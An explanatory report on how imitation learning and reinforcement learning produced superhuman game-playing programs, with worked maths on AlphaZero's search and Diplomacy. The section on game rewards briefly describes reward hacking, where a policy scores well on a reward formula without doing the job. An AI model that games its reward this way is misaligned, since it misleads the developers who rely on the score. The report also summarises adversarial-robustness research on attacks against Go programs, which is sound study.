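# Reinforcement Learning, Imitation and Superhuman Skill across Open-Ended Tasks

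## Two ways to train a machine, and what each produced

Machine learning has two main ways of giving a program a skill. In imitation learning, developers collect records of people doing a task and train the program to predict what those people did. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program attempts the task repeatedly, and training makes the behavior that scores well more likely. RL produced the programs that beat the world's best players at Go and other board games in the 2010s. Imitation, applied to a vast amount of human writing, produced the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These could attempt nearly anything a person can do in text, but for years they did most of it worse than someone who knew the job. Much of that contrast comes from the difference between training a program to predict what people did and training it to score well.

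### The two objectives

Both methods can train the same neural network as a policy, a rule that takes the situation so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. The probability of action a in state s is usually written π(a|s). In chess, the state is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) apply the same scheme to language in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the new state is the text with that token added. Given "The color of the sky", a model picks "is", then "blue", then stops.

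A rollout is one complete attempt, such as a whole game or a whole answer, and the reward is the number that scores it. Chess has a built-in reward because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, but adding words to a sentence doesn't produce a score for the result. Sun and van der Schaar describe language models in these terms and treat the reward as the missing element.

Imitation gets by without one. It takes N recorded pairs of a state and the action a demonstrator chose there, and adjusts the policy to minimise

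L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

The logarithm of a probability close to 1 is close to 0, so the loss is small when the policy gave high probability to what the demonstrators did, and it grows quickly as that probability falls. Training a language model to predict the next word of human text is the same calculation, with the text's writers as the demonstrators.

Reinforcement learning maximises a different quantity:

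J(π) = E[R(τ)], with each rollout τ drawn from π

Here R(τ) is the reward for rollout τ, and E is the average over the rollouts that the policy produces. (Researchers often add a discount so that later rewards count for less.) The first formula instead averages over what people did, so an imitation data set stays the same however good the policy becomes, while RL generates new data every time the policy changes. The second formula includes human behaviour only if someone builds it into the reward.

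### One position under both objectives

A common chess opening shows how much the two can differ. In the Two Knights Defence (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6), White can move a knight to g5 on the fourth turn. Black answers by pushing a pawn to d5, and White's e-pawn captures it. White is now a pawn up, and the knight on g5 attacks f7, which only Black's king defends. The natural reply, recapturing with the knight (5...Nxd5), is poor because White can then sacrifice a knight on f7 and drag the king into the open, an attack known as the Fried Liver. According to Chessigma's *Fried Liver Attack*, a training guide, nearly six in ten club players recapture this way. The best defence is 5...Na5, which ignores the pawn and attacks White's bishop.

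Suppose for simplicity that 60% of the recorded players chose 5...Nxd5 and the other 40% chose 5...Na5. A policy that gives the two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has the lowest possible average loss on this position, 0.67 (using natural logarithms). A policy that gives 5...Na5, the right move, a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.42. The second policy plays better chess but has a much higher loss, because the imitation objective rewards copying the players' habits, including the weak recapture.

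For RL, a win can count as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In Lichess games, White wins 62% of the time after 5...Nxd5 and Black 35%, as the chess blogger vitualis reports in *Fried Liver COUNTER-Attack*. That gives Black an average reward of about 0.37. After 5...Na5, Chessiverse's *Italian Game* reports that White wins 46% and Black 51% among players rated 1200, for an average of about 0.53. A policy that copied the club players would average roughly 0.43 from this position. Shifting any probability from 5...Nxd5 to 5...Na5 would raise that average, so RL pushes the policy towards playing 5...Na5 every time. No expert has to point the move out, but the policy must try it occasionally to get results to learn from.

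These numbers are rough, since they come from different pools of players, and a program learning by self-play would meet stronger opposition than a club player. The two moves should still rank in the same order. In *CRUSH the Fried Liver*, vitualis puts White's objective advantage in the Fried Liver at about one pawn, whereas Chessigma calls the game balanced after 5...Na5.

Experimental evidence supports the same split across the whole game. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) set out to predict the move a human would play, rather than find the best move as chess programs usually do. They took the network design of Leela, an open-source program that learns by self-play, and trained it on human games. The result was Maia, nine models each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. At their best, the Maia models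 predicted between 51% and 53% of human moves, while Leela never got above 46%. Maia was also nearly always better at predicting human blunders. Yet 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to a rating of 3000, higher than any human's.

Making a chess engine weaker did not make it play more like a person. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how far ahead the engine Stockfish could look, the strongest versions were still the best at predicting the moves of fairly weak players. So a program can get better at playing well without getting much better at playing like a person, and vice versa.

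Imitation can still produce good moves, because it copies whatever is in the records and good records contain them. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network, *Maia-2*, that takes the players' ratings as an input. In about 22% of test positions, it predicts an inferior move for players below some rating and the best move for everyone above it. Such a model plays a stronger move when given a higher rating, at least if its data include players of that strength.

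### Narrow, broad, subhuman, superhuman

Most work has no equivalent of chess ratings, so claims about "human level" performance tend to be imprecise outside chess. The most widely used scheme for rating AI systems comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems separately on breadth and performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system, called "broad" below, handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from "Emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "Superhuman" (better than every human).

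The percentiles compare a program with people who already have the skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate adults, not the whole population. In this report, "subhuman" means below the median of that group. "Superhuman" means better than the best individual humans at a stated task, under stated conditions that include the time allowed, the tools each side may use and how much computing the machine may spend. The word is not very informative without those conditions. Morris and colleagues placed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at the 99th percentile and rated only its successor, AlphaZero, superhuman. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) cites the same scheme but calls AlphaGo superhuman.

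*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The paper fixes those experts' technology at its 2010 level, because people can do more with better tools and the human standard would otherwise keep moving. That is a reasonable test for a different and more distant capability. This report uses the best individual as its standard, which is the one the game results met.

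Breadth is harder to define than performance. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade breadth by level. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object to treating every system as either narrow or general. The objection is reasonable, but even the two-category scheme allows for uneven skill. Its ratings describe performance over most tasks, so a broad system with a low overall rating may be far better at a few of them.

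### From game players to language models

By 2019, narrow superhuman systems were no longer a surprise. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) list backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the games in which RL had matched or exceeded human performance. Sun and van der Schaar point out that AlphaGo and AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, started from records of human games, while AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from self-play alone. AlphaGo still went beyond the human games it learned from. Move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol turned the game in its favour, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that no human would have recommended it. Under a pure imitation objective, giving that move a high probability would have counted as an error.

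The other method, training on human text, produced broad systems. A single language model could write essays, answer legal questions and produce working code without being rewarded for any of these tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading models competent at short essays and simple coding, but still at the level of an unskilled person on most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They reasonably disagreed with contemporaries who thought breadth alone made these models general intelligence, because a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the systems of about 2024 still reached only the lowest general level on Morris and colleagues' scale.

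"Broad but subhuman" was therefore a fair description until about 2024, but it is now wrong in several fields. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough. The 2026 results they list include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

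### Silver and Sutton's diagnosis

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton gave an influential explanation of why it took two separate lines of work to get this far. Both have a stake in it, since Silver was the first author of the AlphaGo paper and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. The first half of their explanation is that RL agents "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. They use "simulation" for closed problems with a single, exactly defined reward, and "reality" for open-ended problems with many rewards, most of them apparently ill-defined. An open-ended task in this sense, such as doing research or running a project, has no fixed list of problems and no single score that everybody accepts.

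This half is hard to dispute as history, and the second formula above shows the difficulty. To maximise J(π), a developer needs a reward R and a way to produce a very large number of rollouts. Both are easy to get for a board game. Leike and colleagues had made the point about rewards seven years earlier: Atari games come with a score, but answering emails or running a business does not, and success at such work is defined only by the intentions of the person who wants it done.

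The field gained breadth when it turned to human data, because imitation needs only records, and people have left records of nearly everything they do in words. But according to Silver and Sutton, the field also gave up the agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did when it found strategies that changed how humans play chess and Go. They add that reliance on human data capped performance, because agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

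That last claim is stronger than the evidence they offer for it. The imitation loss does penalise departures from the records, as the chess position showed, but that does not prove that a model trained on records of millions of people can never beat any one of them. Elsewhere in the essay they say, more carefully, that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They also describe systems that had already begun to combine imitation and RL. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more through RL, and went on to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

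So the diagnosis is most accurate for each method on its own. RL lacked rewards and practice material for most of what people do, and nothing in imitation training favored the better move over the more common one. The practical question is what developers have to add to either method to get a system that is both broad and superhuman, and how much of that they had added by the end of 2026.

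## How self-play and search passed the best human players

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, combined imitation and RL with search. Search means using computation before each decision to compare possible continuations. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it with RL in games against itself. DeepMind also trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position. During a game, the policy network selected promising moves to examine, and the value network evaluated the resulting positions.

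Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that the engineers put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000.

In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and the rules of Go. All its training data came from self-play, a form of RL in which the learner's opponent is a current or earlier copy of itself. The program repeats four steps:

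1. A single network takes the position s and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v. The value estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).
2. A tree search uses p and v to explore continuations, and produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually much stronger than p.
3. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing each move from π, until the rules give a result z of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
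4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z. The updated network then goes back to step 1.

(In the first section π stood for any policy. Here, as in DeepMind's papers, it stands for the one that the search produces.)

### One search step in numbers

The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For every move a from a position s, it keeps three numbers. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave the move, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried it, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions reached through it. Each simulation walks down the tree, always taking the move with the highest

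Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN(s,b) / (1 + N(s,a))

ΣN(s,b) is the total number of tries so far across all moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as N(s,a) grows, so Q eventually determines the choice.

The Two Knights position from the first section makes a convenient example, with Black choosing between the natural 5...Nxd5 and the stronger 5...Na5. Suppose the network has the habits of the club players and gives the moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After 16 simulations, the search has tried 5...Nxd5 five times, with an average value of −0.26, and 5...Na5 eleven times, with an average of +0.06. (These averages are the club results of 0.37 and 0.53, converted to a scale from −1 to +1. The rest is invented.) With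 c = 1, the scores are:

- 5...Nxd5: −0.26 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.14
- 5...Na5: 0.06 + 0.4 × 4/12 = 0.19

The next simulation therefore goes through 5...Na5 and follows the same rule from there until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once. If the value is +0.30 for Black, the search includes it in the average for every move on the path. For 5...Na5, N rises to 12 and Q becomes (11 × 0.06 + 0.30)/12 = 0.08.

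AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. If the two averages stayed near −0.26 and +0.06, 5...Nxd5 would get about 70 of those visits and 5...Na5 about 1,530. The shares of the visits, here about 0.04 and 0.96, become π, so the search can reverse the preference of the network that guides it.

The search might still never try a move with a probability close to zero, so AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree, with a weight of 25%. To vary the training games, it also picked the first 30 moves of each game at random in proportion to their visits, instead of always taking the most visited move.

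### Training the network on its own search

Training minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If Black wins (z = 1) and the network had estimated v = 0.1, it is 0.81. The second term multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, and adds up the results. In the chess example it contributes 0.90 to the loss before training, and 0.17 once p equals π.

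This second term is the imitation loss from the first section, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero learns by copying a stronger version of itself, the same network given time to look ahead. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, or of the same model aided by search, is called distillation. In the example, the trained network would play 5...Na5 straight away, and the next search could use its simulations to explore what follows.

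Silver and colleagues measured how much each part contributed after 40 days of training. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The full program reached 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move without search, reached 3,055, not far below the 3,144 of the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. The network had learned much from the searches run during training, but searching during play still added over 2,000 points.

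### Why the loop can keep improving

The search can find better moves than the network alone because it uses the rules of the game to determine exactly what position follows each move. It can then apply the network several moves ahead, where the consequences of a mistake are easier to judge. If the search only reproduced the network's output, the training loop would stall. The results of finished games also keep the value estimates from drifting away from who actually wins.

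Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* when they trained a new network against a strong Go program, so they had to begin with weaker versions of that program. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the learner has both wins and losses to learn from at every level.

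After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations nobody had known. But it was slow to learn "ladders", chains of captures that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn.

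Self-play does not guarantee steady progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, it can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. To guard against getting worse, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. Its successor, AlphaZero, improved without this test.

### From Go to other games

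*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied AlphaZero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with almost the same settings for all three. The main change to the loop was to allow draws, scored as z = 0. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, winning 60 games and losing 40.

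In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but made up for its lower speed by being more selective about which lines it searched. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though that figure is a little misleading because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games at the same time. Deep Blue had already passed the best human players when it beat the world champion in 1997, using search and an evaluation that experts had tuned by hand. AlphaZero's advance was to reach superhuman play without that expert tuning.

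*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. "General" here describes only the training method, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, no longer needed the rules of a game to search. It learns a model of how the game responds to its moves and searches with that model, which let it play Atari video games in addition to the three board games. Games with hidden information took longer to master. In Stratego, players cannot see the identity of enemy pieces, so a program cannot be sure which position to search from. A program called Ataraxos uses a second network to estimate what the hidden pieces are. After 163 million games of self-play, it beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer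 15 games to one, with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

### Human games against self-play in Go

The AlphaGo Zero paper also cleanly compares imitation with RL. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server, using nearly the same loss but with the human player's move in place of π. They then tested how often each network's first choice matched the move a professional had played.

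| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better, and at first it also played better. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

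The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, although it had never trained on one. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network. (According to one sentence in the manuscript, the human-trained network predicted better, but the table of errors shows the reverse.) The self-taught network agreed with professionals about half the time, which suggests that much of what they play is good Go that a program can find without learning from them.

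The KGS games came from amateurs, so a network trained on professional games might have played better. AlphaGo Master provides some evidence on whether human data helps in the long run. It started from human games and then trained with the same RL algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from imitation did not keep it at human level. It then lost to AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not be why it lost.

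### StarCraft II needed the human games

The result was very different in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and sees only part of the map. They first trained it to imitate players in the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games, then refined it on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200.

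On the game's official online ladder, the imitation-only agent averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players but about 2,500 points below the experts whose winning games it was last trained on. After 44 days of further training with RL, AlphaStar's ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players.

RL did not put AlphaStar above the best humans. Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, had a rating of 6,336, higher than any of AlphaStar's three ratings. An earlier version had beaten Wünsch and another professional 10–0, but it could act faster and did not have to move a camera around the map as people do. AlphaStar is therefore better evidence that RL can improve greatly on imitation than that RL had produced a superhuman player under fair conditions.

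Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the human data mattered, using a simplified setup with one map and one pairing of races. The ratings below are on a separate scale, where a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
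| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, RL did not reach the level of the easiest opponent. Random moves in Go still lead to a finished game with a winner, but random actions in StarCraft are very unlikely to build an air force and use it well, because that takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. When RL started from the imitation agent, it reached a rating of 1,020, only 84 points above imitation alone. Most of the further gain came from keeping the agent close to human play during RL, so that it kept trying a range of sensible strategies. These tests used less training than the full system, so RL without human data might have done better with a much longer run.

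StarCraft also has many strategies that form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In simplified tests, agents trained by plain self-play reached nearly the same rating as agents trained against AlphaStar's mixture of opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but they were more likely to lose the ability to beat their own earlier versions. The developers therefore built a "league" of almost 900 past and present players. Some, called exploiters, trained specifically to find weaknesses in either the main agents or the league as a whole. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating in the simplified tests from 1,540 to 1,824.

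### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go programs now have a very large lead against ordinary opposition. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play as AlphaZero did. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game of the three-game match, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a human series win over an engine. Such a win is much weaker evidence of strength if the human had a two-stone start than if the terms were even.

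Yet these programs have weaknesses that stronger play does not reveal. Lee Sedol may have found one in 2016, when his 78th move in the fourth game led AlphaGo into a series of elementary mistakes and its only loss of the match. Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses systematically by training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query that copy's network on any position and was rewarded only for beating it.

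Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely. The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

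This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. With 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and the adversary loses to amateurs. But people can learn the attack, and a Go expert on the research team who studied the games won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

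KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. This stopped the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger versions of this defence, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns improving over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

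| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same | "Gift": KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Same, to May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Same | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
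| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that more search reduced the first attack's win rate from 65% to 27%. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any one known attack took few resources, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But every defended program still lost often to some new attack, usually another version of the cyclic attack, which a novice can learn to stop.

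### Average and worst-case skill

These results are possible because RL maximises average reward over the games that the policy produces. A position that almost never comes up in self-play has almost no effect on that average, however badly the program plays it. Worst-case skill is how well a program does against the opponent best able to exploit it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo is far beyond human level on average and still a long way from being unexploitable.

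Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot will never exploit it. The vision transformer's failure supports this view because it makes the original network design a less likely explanation, although it does not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

Go programs are therefore superhuman in normal play against people trying to play well. However, people can still beat them, and the programs are not better than people in every position, because amateurs handle cyclic positions correctly.

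AlphaStar's league is one attempt to train for the worst case as well as the average, and Wang and colleagues suggest that similar methods could make Go programs more robust, though they would need more computing. It is uncertain how well the league worked, because AlphaStar played its ladder games anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that those games did not directly measure how it would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

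## Why those methods stayed in games

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), the head of DeepMind, said a problem is suitable for AI if it has a vast number of combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go has all of these. Self-play also needs a task that is easy to repeat and an opponent of about the learner's own strength. Most work people do lacks at least one of these conditions.

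### What the games provided

AlphaGo Zero could look ahead because the rules of Go determine the position that follows each move, and it could try a line of play, take it back and try another. An agent working on live websites often can't undo its actions or get the same response twice. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) points out that search engines shuffle their results on purpose and that the same query can return different answers in different sessions. Its example is a purchasing agent that has to find suppliers, compare them, ask about customisation, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If the services respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, all six steps work in only 53% of cases. At 80% per step, the figure is 26%. The calculation assumes independent failures and no retries, so a real agent could do better. In training, such failures also make the reward less informative,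 because a good attempt can get a low score when a service fails.

The score in Go also measures exactly what developers want, which is for the program to win. For most other tasks, they have to write a formula, called a reward function, that stands in for what they want, and a policy can score highly on it without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects examples, concludes that most reward functions have exploitable loopholes and that developers should distrust a new one even after extensive testing.

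Games were also quick and easy to repeat. If each of Leela's 12 million training games were a week-long project instead, doing them one after another would take about 230,000 years. Running them in parallel would be quicker, but each attempt would need its own customers, laboratory or building site.

Finally, self-play matched the difficulty to the learner, because the opponent started out weak and improved along with it. Proving a theorem or writing software involves no such opponent. The task is as hard on the first attempt as on the last, so a policy that starts far below the required level may never succeed.

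### Fifty choices in a row

Suppose a task consists of 50 successive choices between two options, and the reward is 1 if all 50 are right and 0 otherwise. A random policy succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ attempts on average for one success. At a million attempts per second, that takes about 36 years.

Until the first success, every attempt scores 0, even those with 49 right choices, so RL has no better-scoring attempts to make more likely. After a trillion failures, the policy is probably still as random as at the start.

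A little knowledge about each choice changes this completely:

| Chance of being right at each step | Chance of getting all 50 right | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 70% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 56 million |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |

If the policy has a 90% chance of getting each step right, a batch of 1,000 attempts contains about five successes, which is enough for RL to start improving it. Without some prior knowledge, there is no reward to learn from.

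Researchers study this problem in a test called "deep sea", which comes from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step. It reaches the treasure in the bottom right corner only if it moves right on every step. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a version in which the button for "right" differs from square to square, so the agent can't succeed by always pressing the same button.

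The odds above apply to random exploration. An agent that seeks out squares it has little data on can solve the original deep-sea problem in about N attempts. With a neural network, *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) solved grids of depth 250 in 99 out of 100 runs, using a million attempts. But a grid of that size has only 62,500 squares. Systematic exploration is much harder when almost every situation is new and offers an enormous number of actions.

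Developers can also add rewards for partial progress, as OpenAI did for the video game Dota 2. That takes expert knowledge of which steps count as progress, and every added reward is another formula that the policy might exploit.

Even partial rewards may not be enough. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an attempt to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of play in Minecraft, which requires making or finding a long sequence of other items first. An agent that began RL with a random policy earned almost no reward. One that began with a policy trained to imitate human players learned to make an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, find diamonds in almost 20% and make the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. AlphaStar needed human games for the same reason.

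### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy exposed another limit, which more practice does not remove. Seven players fight over a map of Europe and reveal each turn's orders simultaneously. A unit can hold, move or support another unit's move, including that of another player's unit. Players therefore need allies, although only one can win outright, by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. If nobody does, they share the win in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% of a win each. Many researchers use the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

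Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. Like AlphaZero, it learns from the results of its own search, but it uses two separate networks, one to propose actions and one to evaluate positions. Because all players in Diplomacy move at once, the search looks for an equilibrium instead of a single best move. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own.

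A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so DORA also had an exploration problem. In one position from the paper, two actions let Austria dislodge a strong French unit, and a random choice has about a one in a million chance of picking one of them. The developers had DORA start with actions it already scored highly and change the orders of a few neighbouring units. This raised its rating in the two-player game by 96 points, whereas adding random actions raised it by 29.

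DORA was very strong in that version, in which France plays Austria. It averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck, even though they could practise against it beforehand. So neither the huge number of actions nor the lack of human data kept it from superhuman play. (Like KataGo, it still had weaknesses: a program trained specifically to exploit it won more than 85% of their games.)

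The results were very different with seven players. The table below includes SearchBot, an earlier program that combines search with networks trained on human games.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below the 14.3% average when playing among programs that play somewhat like people, but SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. Even two versions of DORA, trained in the same way from different random starting points, did badly when playing with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues reasonably infer that each training run had settled on its own conventions for cooperating, which were of little use to an outsider.

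### Why two-player games are a special case

Chess, Go and two-player Diplomacy are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π,σ) be the first player's average result when that player uses policy π and the opponent uses σ. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any finite game of this kind

max over π of min over σ of u(π,σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π,σ)

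The left side is the best result the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows π and replies perfectly. The right side is the lowest result the opponent can hold the first player to. Because the two are equal, a player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least this result on average, whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game, such a player doesn't lose on average. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy is to play each move with probability one third. Some games have several equilibria, but they all guarantee the same result, so self-play only has to find one.

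Cooperation removes this guarantee. Suppose players A and B can capture a province if one attacks and the other supports the attack. "A attacks, B supports" and "B attacks, A supports" are both equilibria. One training run may settle on the first and another on the second, and players from the same run will work together perfectly. But if an A from the second run meets a B from the first, both give support and nobody attacks.

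More self-play doesn't help, because nothing in those games shows which convention people use. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of language. Agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained.

Self-play can also work in games with more than two players. It worked in six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate. In Dota 2, the members of each team share all their information, so the game is equivalent to a two-player game.

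### Keeping self-play close to human play

The 2022 paper introduced Diplodocus, which kept most of DORA's training method but added human data. The developers first trained a network to imitate human games. During self-play, a penalty discouraged players from departing from that network's choices. The strength of the penalty varied, so Diplodocus learned to deal with both players who stick closely to human habits and players who mainly try to win. In its own games it used a weak penalty, which let it choose better moves than a typical person would.

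Starting from human play was not enough if the self-play that followed was unrestricted. A program trained that way drifted away from human moves and scored 15% against a mixed group of other programs. In the same test, DORA scored 13% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

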